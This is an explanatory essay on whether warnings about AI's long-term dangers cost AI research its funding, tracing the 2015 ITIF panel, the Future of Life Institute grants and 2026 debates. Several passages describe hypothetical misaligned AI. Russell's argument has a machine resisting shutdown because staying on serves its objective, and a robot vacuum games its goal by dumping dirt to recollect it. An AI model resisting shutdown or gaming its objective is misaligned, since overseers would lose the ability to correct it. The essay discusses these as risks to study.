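# Warnings about AI's long-term effects and the fear that they cost AI research its funding

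## The dispute and how AI research is paid for

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long worried that machines more capable than people could do great harm, even escape human control, and have believed that somebody has to prepare for this well in advance. They have also worried that talk of such harm frightens funders, so that useful work loses its money. These worries conflict because preparing for a danger usually means talking about it in public.

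The two sides debated in Washington on 30 June 2015, at a panel on superintelligent computers held by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank. ITIF's announcement, *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?* (2015), contrasted the public fears of Elon Musk and Bill Gates with the view that such fears are "detrimental to technological progress". Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, held that view and wanted the United States to double or triple AI research. According to InsideSources, he complained that talking about AI "in these apocalyptic terms" led "in the exact opposite direction". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, spoke instead about the risk itself. He said that whether AI threatens the human race depends on what people do, and that there was "not nearly enough work on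 making sure it isn't a threat".

Atkinson and Russell disagreed less than this suggests. Atkinson supported money for safety measures, and according to CIO even the gloomiest scientists on the panel wanted research on superintelligent computers to continue. Atkinson's complaint was that legislators and journalists turn against the field when they hear "we could all die." Russell argued that work must begin long enough before a problem arrives for a solution to be ready. They can both be right, in which case they disagree only about how much money a warning costs the field and how much preparation it prompts.

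### Terms

Long-term effects are the consequences of AI more capable than today's, including loss of human control, not the harms AI already causes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and counts loss of control as a malfunction, along with ordinary unreliability. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes the report's definition of loss of control, in which one or more general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". A case can meet that definition without any deaths, and the same paper notes that outcomes would vary in severity.

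"Long-term" here describes what the machines can do, not a fixed date. The 2015 panellists put superhuman machines anywhere from 5 to 150 years away, according to ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?*. In November 2026, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* collected statements about dangers only months away. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. His view is an outlier, as most people who share his fears expect such extremes in a few years at the earliest, and outsiders contest many of their premises.

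Alarm means public warnings of catastrophe from AI, whether or not they are true. The funding-loss argument is the claim that alarm leads governments, firms or donors to spend less on AI research. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, drew a finer distinction in Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026), saying that "Warning is good, scaring is less good". This distinction is hard to apply because the same sentence may inform one listener and scare another.

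AI safety research aims to keep AI systems reliable, under human control and aligned with human aims. A laboratory can do this research without publicly warning that AI may end the world, which is roughly what Atkinson wanted. The press tends to conflate the research with the warnings, partly because, as Mother Jones observed, a small circle of nonprofits that chiefly fear existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or its whole future) has nearly monopolised the phrase "AI safety".

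An AI winter is a period when funding for AI research and interest in it fall sharply, as happened in the mid-1970s and late 1980s. The term, modeled on "nuclear winter", dates from the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). According to the Wikipedia article *AI winter*, people there had in mind a chain reaction in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press, funders make severe cuts, and serious research ends. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a panel at that meeting on the "deep unease" among longtime AI researchers, who thought that expectations had risen too high and would end in disaster. They feared that AI would disappoint, whereas the argument that warnings about AI reduce funding requires a winter that begins because the public expects AI to succeed and dreads the result.

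### Who pays, and who decides

Money for AI research comes from government grants, companies, venture investors and philanthropists, and different people control each.

More groups have a say in government funding than in any other kind. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) supplies about a quarter of federal support for university research, mainly as grants, but Congress sets its budget. The NSF submits a request each year, and its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists AI among its agency-wide investments. The House and Senate appropriations committees then write spending bills. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* funds the NSF from the same $81.1 billion as the FBI and the space agency NASA, so a machine learning grant competes indirectly with crime-fighting and a return to the Moon. After Congress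 approves the money, NSF staff choose projects with advice from outside reviewers.

The White House and its budget office influence research funding both before and after Congress appropriates it. Widder (2026), in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, argues from twenty years of budgets that the agency's standing in the executive branch collapsed while the appropriations committees kept defending it. According to UA.News' *Lofgren questions NSF over $1.4 billion for research*, which relays American press reports, Representative Zoe Lofgren asked the NSF why it had not distributed $1.4 billion that Congress had appropriated. Unnamed sources said that the administration wanted to move the money to other priorities, including AI.

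Kovac reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) that in July 2026 the government promised billions for AI, while the White House's senior science adviser told lawmakers that total federal funding for science would fall in 2027. A smaller science budget is therefore not evidence that fear of AI has reduced its funding. Some of the money for "AI" also buys AI tools for chemists and physicists rather than paying for AI research. Budget totals can remain undecided for months. The Stand Up for Science Foundation described the 2027 levels as unsettled in *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, with temporary funding due to run out on 11 December 2026.

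Companies pay for most work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They pay researchers and buy lasting assets, mainly data centres and chips (capital expenditure, or capex). Executives and boards make these decisions, sometimes with very few people involved. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reviewed the prospectus that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed before selling shares to the public. He concluded that a special class of share will let the founders largely run the company indefinitely, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust meant to check the founders' power.

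Past commitments limit Anthropic more than its trust does. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company's revenue depends mostly on how much customers use its models, while many infrastructure costs are fixed, so slow growth could strain its cash. Anthropic can hardly cancel a data centre over a week of bad press, though it would quickly notice if customers left.

The partners of a venture capital firm choose which young companies to buy shares in, usually with money they manage for pension funds, endowments and rich families. Once a company lists on a stock exchange, as Anthropic did in November 2026, fund managers and ordinary investors can buy its shares too. All of these investors base their decisions on expected returns, so a research programme matters to them to the extent that it may lead to something that sells.

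Philanthropists answer to almost nobody, and they have sometimes funded research because they were alarmed about AI. FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* reported that in the week of the Washington panel, Musk gave $7 million to researchers studying the risks of AI. He had called AI humanity's biggest existential threat the autumn before. Two of the panellists, Russell and the roboticist Manuela Veloso, held grants from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with such risks, according to Krakovna's *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares* (2015). So warnings had already brought in some research money by the time Atkinson said they would drive it away. The amounts were tiny compared with what was spent on making machines more capable. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on controlling advanced AI, told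 the same panel that this spending came to billions of dollars a year.

### From a warning to a budget

A warning can harm a research project only if someone with power over its money, staff or permits hears it and acts on it. This can happen in at least five ways.

Warnings could most directly reduce AI research funding through government appropriations. According to ITIF's account of the panel, Atkinson warned that "doomsday scenarios" could dry up funds for research. Frightened legislators might approve less money, or agencies might stop asking for it. If he was right, AI budgets should fall relative to those for the rest of science after warnings become more prominent.

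Regulation can stop AI research without cutting its funding, at least for a while. ITIF (2016) feared that policymakers would "ratchet back the pace of progress", and Senator Bernie Sanders has since proposed a bill that would do something close to that. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, the bill would require companies developing advanced AI to suspend that work until regulators set safety requirements. It would also permanently ban superintelligence, with prison for executives who break the law. Sanders plans to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January 2027. The prospect of a ban might affect investors even before the bill passes.

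Huang has stressed the effect of warnings on investors' confidence. In January 2026, Gizmodo reported him saying that pessimism was "scaring people from making the investments in AI" that would make it safer and more useful. Investors' own comments mostly suggest otherwise. For *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Peck (2026) asked analysts in September whether investors cared, days after Anthropic insiders had warned that AI could destroy humanity. Naveen Sarma of the ratings firm S&P said "No." Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the danger might even help sales, because companies and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI.

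The next month Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). The company then completed the biggest initial share offering in history, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. This counts against Huang's claim but doesn't refute it, because nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without the warnings. Investors may also discount such language, since companies going public routinely list every risk they can think of, as the finance professor Jay Ritter noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In Peck's article, the investor Paul Kedrosky said some of his peers fear a less direct loss, in which doom talk prompts the White House to take a stake in the company, diluting everyone else's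 holdings.

Critics have also concluded from investors' calm that companies spread alarm as marketing. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* disputes this, arguing that researchers outside the companies are just as worried and that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. However, even a sincere warning can raise a share price, so this argument about motives does not settle how the warnings affect investment.

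Alarm could also cause AI projects to lose people. Ma (2026) reported Huang's view that those who warn of an AI apocalypse mean to help but that their predictions will backfire. Huang was arguing against forecasts that AI will wipe out much of the workforce, which might deter students from training for jobs they expect to vanish. People already in the field may also quit for reasons of conscience. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions of dollars in shares, because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives". But other kinds of research may gain when someone leaves a laboratory. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit for AI safety research, and by late 2026 he sat on OpenAI's board.

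The last route is public acceptance, which matters most where research needs land, water and electricity. Sanders told the Senate that Americans had voted on 47 local initiatives about AI data centres in 2026, and that only one in favour of building had passed, according to UA.News' *US Senator Sanders calls AI an emergency*. This count comes from a campaigner, and it is weak evidence of why people voted as they did, since a town may reject a data centre because of electricity bills rather than fear of human extinction.

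Each route has its own decision-makers and leaves its own records, in appropriations acts, statutes, share sales, hiring and local ballots. Researchers can therefore test each one separately, and a result for one doesn't carry over to the rest. The same warning might prompt a donation, have no effect on a fund manager and lead voters to reject a building permit. Tests also have to separate the effects of warnings from those of the accidents that often accompany them. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, told Peck that he worried far less about AI ending humanity than about operational or security failures. If funding falls in a month that had both a grim open letter and a serious security breach, the breach may be the cause.

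### Eight dates and four positions

The content of the warnings has changed less than their audience. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, a sceptical essay on the alarm of autumn 2026, points out that the claims which caused such a stir were "nothing new". The main dates are these:

- 1951: The mathematician Alan Turing raises the prospect of machines taking control, with a nod to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, in a piece that appeared in print only after his death.
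- 1960: Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warns in the journal *Science* that people may be unable to interfere with a fast machine in time, and so had better be sure of the purpose they give it.
- 1984: AAAI members debate whether inflated expectations will bring on an "AI winter".
- 2009: An AAAI panel meets at Asilomar, California, to consider the long-term future of AI.
- 2014: The philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
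- 2015: Atkinson and Russell argue in Washington.
- 2023: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, leaves Google to speak freely about the dangers.
- 2026: Coxon's resignation sets off a new wave of alarm in September; on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that the company has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safety.

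Four positions recur over these years, and people can hold more than one. The first is that people should discuss the long term early, because work on controlling powerful machines must start well before the machines exist. The second is that people should avoid alarm, because frightening talk endangers research that would do a great deal of good. The third is that the profession should study the long term calmly, among experts, without forecasting doom. The fourth is that the field should deliberately slow down, because AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe.

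Russell belongs to at least two of these camps. In 2013 he chaired a session called "What If We Succeed?" at a leading international AI conference. The speakers included a former AAAI president and the developer of Google's driverless car. Bryson (2013), in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, remembered the discussion as "intense but cordial".

Advocates of slowing down disagree about how far to go. Amodei wants a slower pace but calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", while Representative Greg Casar, Sanders's partner on the bill, wants to outlaw AI "too powerful for humans to control", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). More than half of the AI researchers in a survey that Sandle described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) also favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Supporters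 of a ban could fully accept the argument that warnings reduce funding and still keep warning, because they want less money to go into building such systems.

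## The case for discussing AI's long-term effects early

Engineers usually find a machine's faults by running it, and then fix them. People who want to discuss AI's long-term effects early worry that this won't work for a machine capable enough to prevent the repair. Engineers would have to get the important things right before running such a machine, and someone would have to work out what those things are well before then.

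People have worried about losing control of intelligent machines since the field began. Turing considered turning off the power as a safeguard but had little faith in it, and Wiener feared that people would be too slow to step in. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, added that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so its successors could far surpass people. He expected the first such machine to be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so people can't count on a more intelligent machine to be kinder.

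Russell made the case in terms of ordinary engineering in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, a 2019 article taken from his book *Human Compatible*. Researchers normally build a machine to pursue a fixed objective as well as it can. But people can't write down everything they care about, and a very capable machine may wreck whatever the objective leaves out. The machine would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve its objective while it is off. Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, had argued that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. Russell replied that a machine needs no such instinct, because staying on helps it achieve nearly any objective.

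This argument applies to machines that pursue an objective single-mindedly, and whether companies will build them is a separate question. But the machines may not need to be superhuman to be dangerous. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) thought it conceivable that AI could cause human extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence.

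### Lead time

Russell's main argument about timing was that when to start depends on how long the preparation will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, he argued, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on a defence, because nobody could say in advance how long the work would take. The comparison makes his case look slightly stronger than it is, because astronomers would know the asteroid's date and path, and so what they had to deflect, while AI researchers in 2019 knew neither when superhuman machines would come nor how they would work.

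The latest safe date to start learning to control superhuman machines is the date they arrive minus the time the work takes. Both are guesses, so it helps to try a range of each. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that the machines will arrive in 20, 40 or 60 years, that learning to control them will take 10, 20 or 30 years, and that all nine combinations are equally likely. Researchers who start today finish in time in eight of the nine cases. They fail only if the machines arrive in 20 years and the work takes 30. The table shows how often researchers finish in time if they wait, and how the results change if the machines arrive sooner.

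| Illustrative assumptions | Start now | Start in 10 years | Start in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines in 20, 40 or 60 years; 10, 20 or 30 years of work to do | 8 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Machines in 3, 10 or 25 years; 10, 20 or 30 years of work to do | 3 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Machines in 3, 10 or 25 years; 0, 10 or 20 years of work to do | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

Starting work on AI's long-term effects now is too early only if waiting would do no harm. Researchers would have to be able to start later and still finish before superhuman machines arrived, even if the machines came as early as is plausible and the work took as long as is plausible. If superhuman machines were impossible for 60 years and the work could not take more than 30, researchers could spend the next 30 years on something else.

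AI researchers were much less confident than that even in 2016, when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed them. According to Critch and Krueger, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within nine years, and a 50% chance within 45 years. Respondents in Asia expected this in 30 years, and those in North America in 74.

Some forecasts have since become much shorter, the most extreme case being Christiano's warning about the next six months. Others doubt that anyone can predict when such machines will arrive. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody knows when AI will transform the world and that nobody should be sure, because there isn't enough evidence. In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he was still saying that people make big mistakes in thinking about such dates.

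Short forecasts make it more urgent to start early, but less likely that doing so will be enough. In the second row of the table, the machines arrive sooner but the work takes as long as before, and starting now is enough in only three of nine cases. Anyone who believes those numbers should want to start immediately, but should also expect that it is probably too late for research alone. This is one reason some of Russell's allies now want to slow AI down.

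Researchers have already made a start, though. In the third row, they have already done ten years of useful work, and they finish in time in six cases instead of three. If half of that work went into problems that turned out not to matter, they finish in time in four. So an early start helps a good deal, but only if much of the early work applies to the machines that are eventually built.

Nobody knows how much work remains on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. *How Hard a Problem Is Alignment?* tried to estimate this in 2026 by comparing the field's progress with progress on other hard problems after a similar amount of effort. Governments face a similar problem, which the International AI Safety Report calls an "evidence dilemma". The report is chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the neural-network method behind current AI. Governments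 may choose badly if they act early on weak evidence, but they may act too late if they wait for strong evidence.

### Whether naming a risk means opposing AI

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, accused Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking of Luddism for talking about AI's dangers. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook said that people who argue against AI are arguing against safer cars and better diagnoses. Russell found this bizarre, because nobody thinks nuclear engineers are Luddites or against electricity when they point out that the fission reaction has to be controlled.

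Russell also thought the argument from benefits was backwards. If AI promised no benefits, nobody would build it, and there would be no danger to discuss. He thought the decline of nuclear power after its accidents had shown that the benefits won't arrive either if nobody deals with the risks. The psychologist Steven Pinker had said that the safety culture of advanced societies would take care of the risks without special warnings. Russell replied that a safety culture consists of people pointing out how things might fail.

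The claim that unmitigated risks destroy the benefits is strongest for human extinction, since no one would be left to benefit. It is weaker for smaller disasters, which would reduce the benefits without eliminating them, and somebody would have to weigh that loss against the cost of precautions.

Russell's reply also doesn't address most of Atkinson's complaint, because a warning from someone who loves AI can still frighten legislators. Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark nevertheless answered Atkinson along similar lines.

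### The open letter of 2015 and its grants

The Future of Life Institute, whose president is Tegmark, had already tried a quiet form of early discussion. It gathered AI researchers in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January 2015, and a week later more than 70 scientists had signed its open letter, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. More than 11,000 people eventually signed.

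The letter in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is calm in tone. It describes the huge benefits expected from AI, mentions "potential pitfalls", and recommends more research because "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It gives no dates and does not mention extinction. LeCun and Etzioni both signed it, four years before Russell criticized them. Jensen Huang, who now complains about fearmongering, also signed it.

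With the letter came a research agenda, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, later published as an article. Much of it concerns the near future, including jobs, liability for self-driving cars, privacy and autonomous weapons. For the technical work they set out four problems:

- Verification: proving that a system has the properties its designers specified.
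- Validity: making sure that those properties are the right ones. If designers ask a robot vacuum cleaner to collect as much dirt as possible, it may dump its dirt on the floor and collect it again.
- Security: keeping outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control: letting people correct the system after it has started running.

They then posed the same four problems for much more capable machines, such as systems that rewrite themselves or that have reasons to avoid being switched off. This overlap helps the case for starting early, because work on the shared problems has some value even if superhuman machines never arrive.

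Russell and colleagues compared research on AI's long-term effects to home insurance. People insure their houses against fire without thinking a fire likely, so a modest research budget makes sense if the chance of superhuman machines is merely not negligible. They also distrusted confident denials that such machines will arrive. Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the greatest nuclear physicist of his time, called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The insurance comparison is limited because insurers know how often houses burn down, and nobody has such figures for AI. It supports a modest budget, which is all Russell and colleagues asked for, but gives little guidance on a large one.

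Musk announced a $10 million donation on 15 January, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. About 300 researchers and groups then applied for a total of $105 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016), and 37 projects won awards. The institute gave the total awarded as $7.1 million at the time and as $6.5 million in its later *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, while the individual awards in the annual report add up to about $6.7 million. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had made AI risk one of its priorities, contributed $1,186,000 of the total because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded.

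Bostrom's policy research centre at Oxford got by far the largest award, $1.5 million, and the smallest was $20,000. Russell got $342,727 for work on giving machines human values. Most of the projects addressed less exotic problems than those in the public debate. Veloso's team wanted machines to explain their decisions, and Tom Dietterich, president of AAAI, wanted them to notice when they faced something unfamiliar. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) announced the awards in the week that a new *Terminator* film opened, and quoted Tegmark's complaint that the film's scenario "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI".

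The letter's traceable effect on public research money was small but positive. According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), a programme director at the National Science Foundation contacted Russell partly because of the letter, and Russell argued for similar language in one of the agency's calls for proposals. White House reports on AI also cited the institute's open letters, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017). This is what one would expect if calm discussion is harmless, but it is much weaker evidence about the effects of alarm, since the letter contained hardly any.

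The best-known signatories of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 statement have since become blunter. In 2025 Russell, Hinton and Bengio signed another of the institute's statements, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it.

### Too far away, or the wrong machines

Andrew Ng, a leading machine learning researcher, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". Russell replied that a distant problem can still need early work if the work takes long enough, as it would with an asteroid on course to hit Earth. He also pointed out that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are spending heavily to make machines more capable. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without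 considering what people would breathe there.

Ng's comparison depends on the danger being very far off. *The AI Wars* (Conn, 2015) describes a conference debate in December 2015 at which he used the star system Alpha Centauri instead of Mars, and both he and LeCun said that another AI winter might well come first. Five years later, Critch and Krueger noted that the winter some people had expected in the 2010s did not seem to have come. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, told the audience at the 2015 debate that it is better to prepare ahead of time than to start once the answers are needed. Even Ng was glad that somebody was studying the ethics of AI, though he didn't want to do it himself.

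Sceptics and believers therefore differed little on what to do in practice. *Book Review*, the Slate Star Codex blog's piece on *Human Compatible*, repeats a joke from the book that both sides want a couple of bright people to start on the problem, without any panic or bans, and differ only in which part they emphasise. The joke is now dated because many believers do want bans.

The economist Robin Hanson has made a better case for waiting than Ng did. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, from September 2019, he said that people would know more about the problem later and that useful safety work usually starts from concrete designs, which did not yet exist for advanced AI. He also expected clear signs of trouble before it was too late. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* he added that money invested now would pay for far more analysis later. He made an exception for "foom",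 slang for a sudden leap in which one machine outruns everybody, as the title of *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* suggests, but he thought such a leap unlikely. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* lists, in reply, reasons to hurry that don't depend on a sudden leap.

Hanson's argument for waiting depends on the designs being unknown. But many of the people in the field interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) expected the first human-level AI to be a larger, modified version of current language models. If they are right, researchers now have the concrete systems that Hanson wanted them to wait for, and his 2019 advice is no longer a reason to wait.

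The advice may still have been good in 2019. Ord took a middle position in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. He argued that people see distant problems less clearly, so detailed work done too soon may be misdirected, but that choosing a direction and building up a field are worth more early on because later work depends on them.

Early warnings also carry a risk, because people who hear for decades about a disaster that hasn't happened may stop listening before it does. Arguments about lead time mostly avoid this risk because they name no date and because preparation, like insurance, isn't wasted if the disaster never comes. Critch and Krueger were similarly careful in 2020, when they wrote that AI systems then in use posed no existential risk. Christiano's six-month forecast is more exposed because it can be checked against a date. If May 2027 passes without the event he described,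 people will hold the forecast against him, even though he spoke only of a reasonable chance, and perhaps also against colleagues who never agreed with it.

### What the early research was good for

The objection that early research would study the wrong systems was partly right. Open Philanthropy said in 2015 that it was too soon to know which lines of research would matter, and it noted that deep learning got less than its share of the awards. Today's language models came from deep learning. In 2026, *How Hard a Problem Is Alignment?* recalled that in mid-2022 most people in the field had not begun to think about aligning such models, and that much of the progress came afterwards.

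The clearest success from before 2020 is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People pick the better of two answers from a model. Researchers train a second model to predict these choices, then train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. Christiano, who had received $50,000 in the 2015 round for a project on human oversight, worked on this method at OpenAI from 2017. It later helped turn raw language models into assistants like ChatGPT. Somebody would probably have developed it anyway, because it makes products better. Some safety researchers think it did harm for the same reason, by speeding up the race to build more capable systems.

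*Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir by the researcher who initiated a 2023 public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, describes how other researchers took up alignment because it was useful for language models and mostly ignored extinction. The memoirist thinks the popular methods do little to make AI trustworthy, and insisted on pointing this out in an early research agenda. Developers may therefore have solved alignment well enough to sell AI but not to make it safe. Critch and Krueger similarly warned in 2020 that a method can make people feel safer than they are if it works on weak systems but fails on strong ones.

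The more theoretical work has produced fewer visible results so far. A commenter on the essay *The AI people have been right a lot* could not name a single alignment breakthrough from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 25 years. This is one self-described outsider's impression. Some of that work also concerns machines nobody has built yet, so it may still prove useful.

The grants of 2015 are easier to judge as an attempt to start a field. Open Philanthropy reported that they had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers by 2017, but it thought only four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. It also suspected that some researchers had put a safety label on work they would have done anyway. The average project it examined cost about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected to pay for one graduate student. The grants gave a start to some people who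 later mattered a great deal. Dario Amodei, who reviewed proposals in 2015, was Christiano's manager at OpenAI two years later and now runs Anthropic.

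## The case that alarm endangers AI research and its funding

Most people who complain about alarm have no quarrel with research on keeping AI safe. They object to frightening the people who control money and permits. Individual critics stress different parts of the complaint, but the whole argument needs four premises:

1. Public warnings of catastrophe reach the people who pay for AI research or can restrict it.
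2. Those people then pay less, or pay only for work on controlling AI.
3. Slower progress in AI costs lives and income.
4. The danger is too remote or too unlikely to justify that cost.

The first two premises are empirical, and researchers can check them against budgets, investments and laws. The third is only partly empirical, because it depends on a forecast of what AI would have achieved with the lost funding. The fourth combines a forecast with a value judgement, since people who agree on the odds of a disaster may still disagree about how much to give up to lower them.

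The argument also depends on the assumption that warnings do little to make AI safer, because a warning that prevented a catastrophe would be worth a good deal of lost funding. Critics of alarm seldom state this assumption outright.

### The quarrel of 2015 and 2016

Atkinson made the best-known version of the argument. He put it to the other speakers at ITIF's panel in June 2015, none of whom wanted AI research to stop. According to FedScoop, Soares said, "The call to action is not, 'Stop doing AI.'" When Atkinson scolded the panel for suggesting that everybody could die, Soares replied that even a five percent chance of AI wiping out humanity would be a huge deal. But Soares admitted that the press made things sound worse. InsideSources reported that he told the audience how hard it was to appear in a news article "without two pictures of the Terminator". Legislators may therefore hear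 something more frightening than what the researcher said, which supports Atkinson's worry but puts part of the blame on editors.

The researchers' own words could also be frightening. Russell said that if the field succeeded, it would drive the human race off a cliff, and that it was hoping to run out of gas first. He meant that researchers should change direction, but Atkinson's dismay is easy to understand.

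Veloso and Atkinson were the two panelists least worried about superintelligence. Veloso thought that a robot that played soccer very well in 2050 would still be unable to scramble eggs, and she compared AI to texting, which causes car crashes but which nobody proposes removing from phones. Even so, she said "We need research on safety and coexistence", according to CIO's *Will A.I. drive the human race off a cliff* (2015). ITIF recorded that she wanted more funding to build protections into future AI, and that Atkinson agreed such work should already be happening.

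According to CIO, Atkinson even agreed with Russell that people should turn down a benefit, however important, if the risk were too high. But he thought that machines would have no intentions of their own "for a very long, long time", so his case against alarm depended heavily on the fourth premise.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech saw no sense in worrying about safety until basic research was funded. But he also told the panel that AI researchers were "an arrogant crew" who needed outside help. He suggested to FedScoop that applicants for National Science Foundation grants should explain the social implications of their work, without an ethics panel judging their answers. This would have moved some of the discussion from newspapers to the grant system, where it would have alarmed fewer people.

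On 21 December 2015, ITIF announced ten nominees for its annual Luddite Award, named after Ned Ludd, who is said to have led the English machine-breakers of the early nineteenth century. ITIF (2015) wrote that modern Luddites wield "bad ideas" instead of sledgehammers. The nominees included "alarmists" such as Musk, Hawking and Gates, campaigners against autonomous weapons, states that had restricted licence plate readers, and the paper industry, which opposed electronic labels. The previous year's winners were four states that had stopped Tesla, Musk's car company, from selling directly to customers.

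The Kurzweil Library's *AI ‘alarmists’ nominated for 2015 ‘Luddite Award’* (2015) quotes Atkinson's warning that a continued campaign against AI "could potentially dry up funding for AI research", except for money spent on "how to control, rather than enable AI". He asked what legislator would want to be known as "the godfather of the technology that destroyed the human race".

The exception for control makes his prediction harder to test. If frightened funders moved money from building AI to restraining it, total spending on AI research could stay the same while the research Atkinson cared about shrank. A fair test would have to count the two kinds separately, which is hard because much research belongs to both.

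In remarks quoted by Gizmodo, Atkinson also said it "should not be debatable" that autonomous machines were "more like a century than a decade" away. Gizmodo's writer thought the worry about funding was overstated and pointed to OpenAI, which Musk and others had just founded with a promised $1 billion.

**The reply.** Three days after the nominations, Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, answered ITIF on three points.

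Russell and Tegmark first answered the charge of Luddism. Thousands of AI researchers had endorsed the call to keep AI beneficial, and Musk had landed a rocket only days before. Turing and Wiener had both seen that superhuman machines could cause trouble. If people like these were Luddites, Russell and Tegmark wrote, the word had lost its meaning. They said they aimed to keep AI research going by making sure it stayed beneficial, and they cited Musk's $10 million and a further $15 million from the Leverhulme Foundation. They answered the insult better than they answered the argument about funding. Russell has since come to support a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe, which is closer to what Atkinson feared.

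Russell and Tegmark's second point concerned autonomous weapons. ITIF had argued that trying to ban them would harm both AI research and national security. Russell and Tegmark replied that biologists and chemists had supported bans on biological and chemical weapons, and that both sciences had flourished afterwards. This is the closest thing to historical evidence in the exchange, and it supports their view. But those bans covered one use of each science, whereas warnings about superintelligence concern something that many AI researchers are trying to build. Russell and Tegmark also accused Atkinson of suggesting that researchers should hide risks to humanity to protect their funding. That was harsh, because he had publicly supported work on those risks, though he wanted people to talk about them less.

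Third, they defended research on long-term safety, which they believed ITIF considered unnecessary and harmful to funding. They replied that the hardest questions might take decades to answer, and that researchers' predictions in surveys of when superhuman AI would arrive ranged from fairly soon to never. They also argued that if nobody learned how to control AI, a local failure like the stock market's "Flash Crash" could damage public confidence and slow research, which would make accidents a greater threat to the field than warnings.

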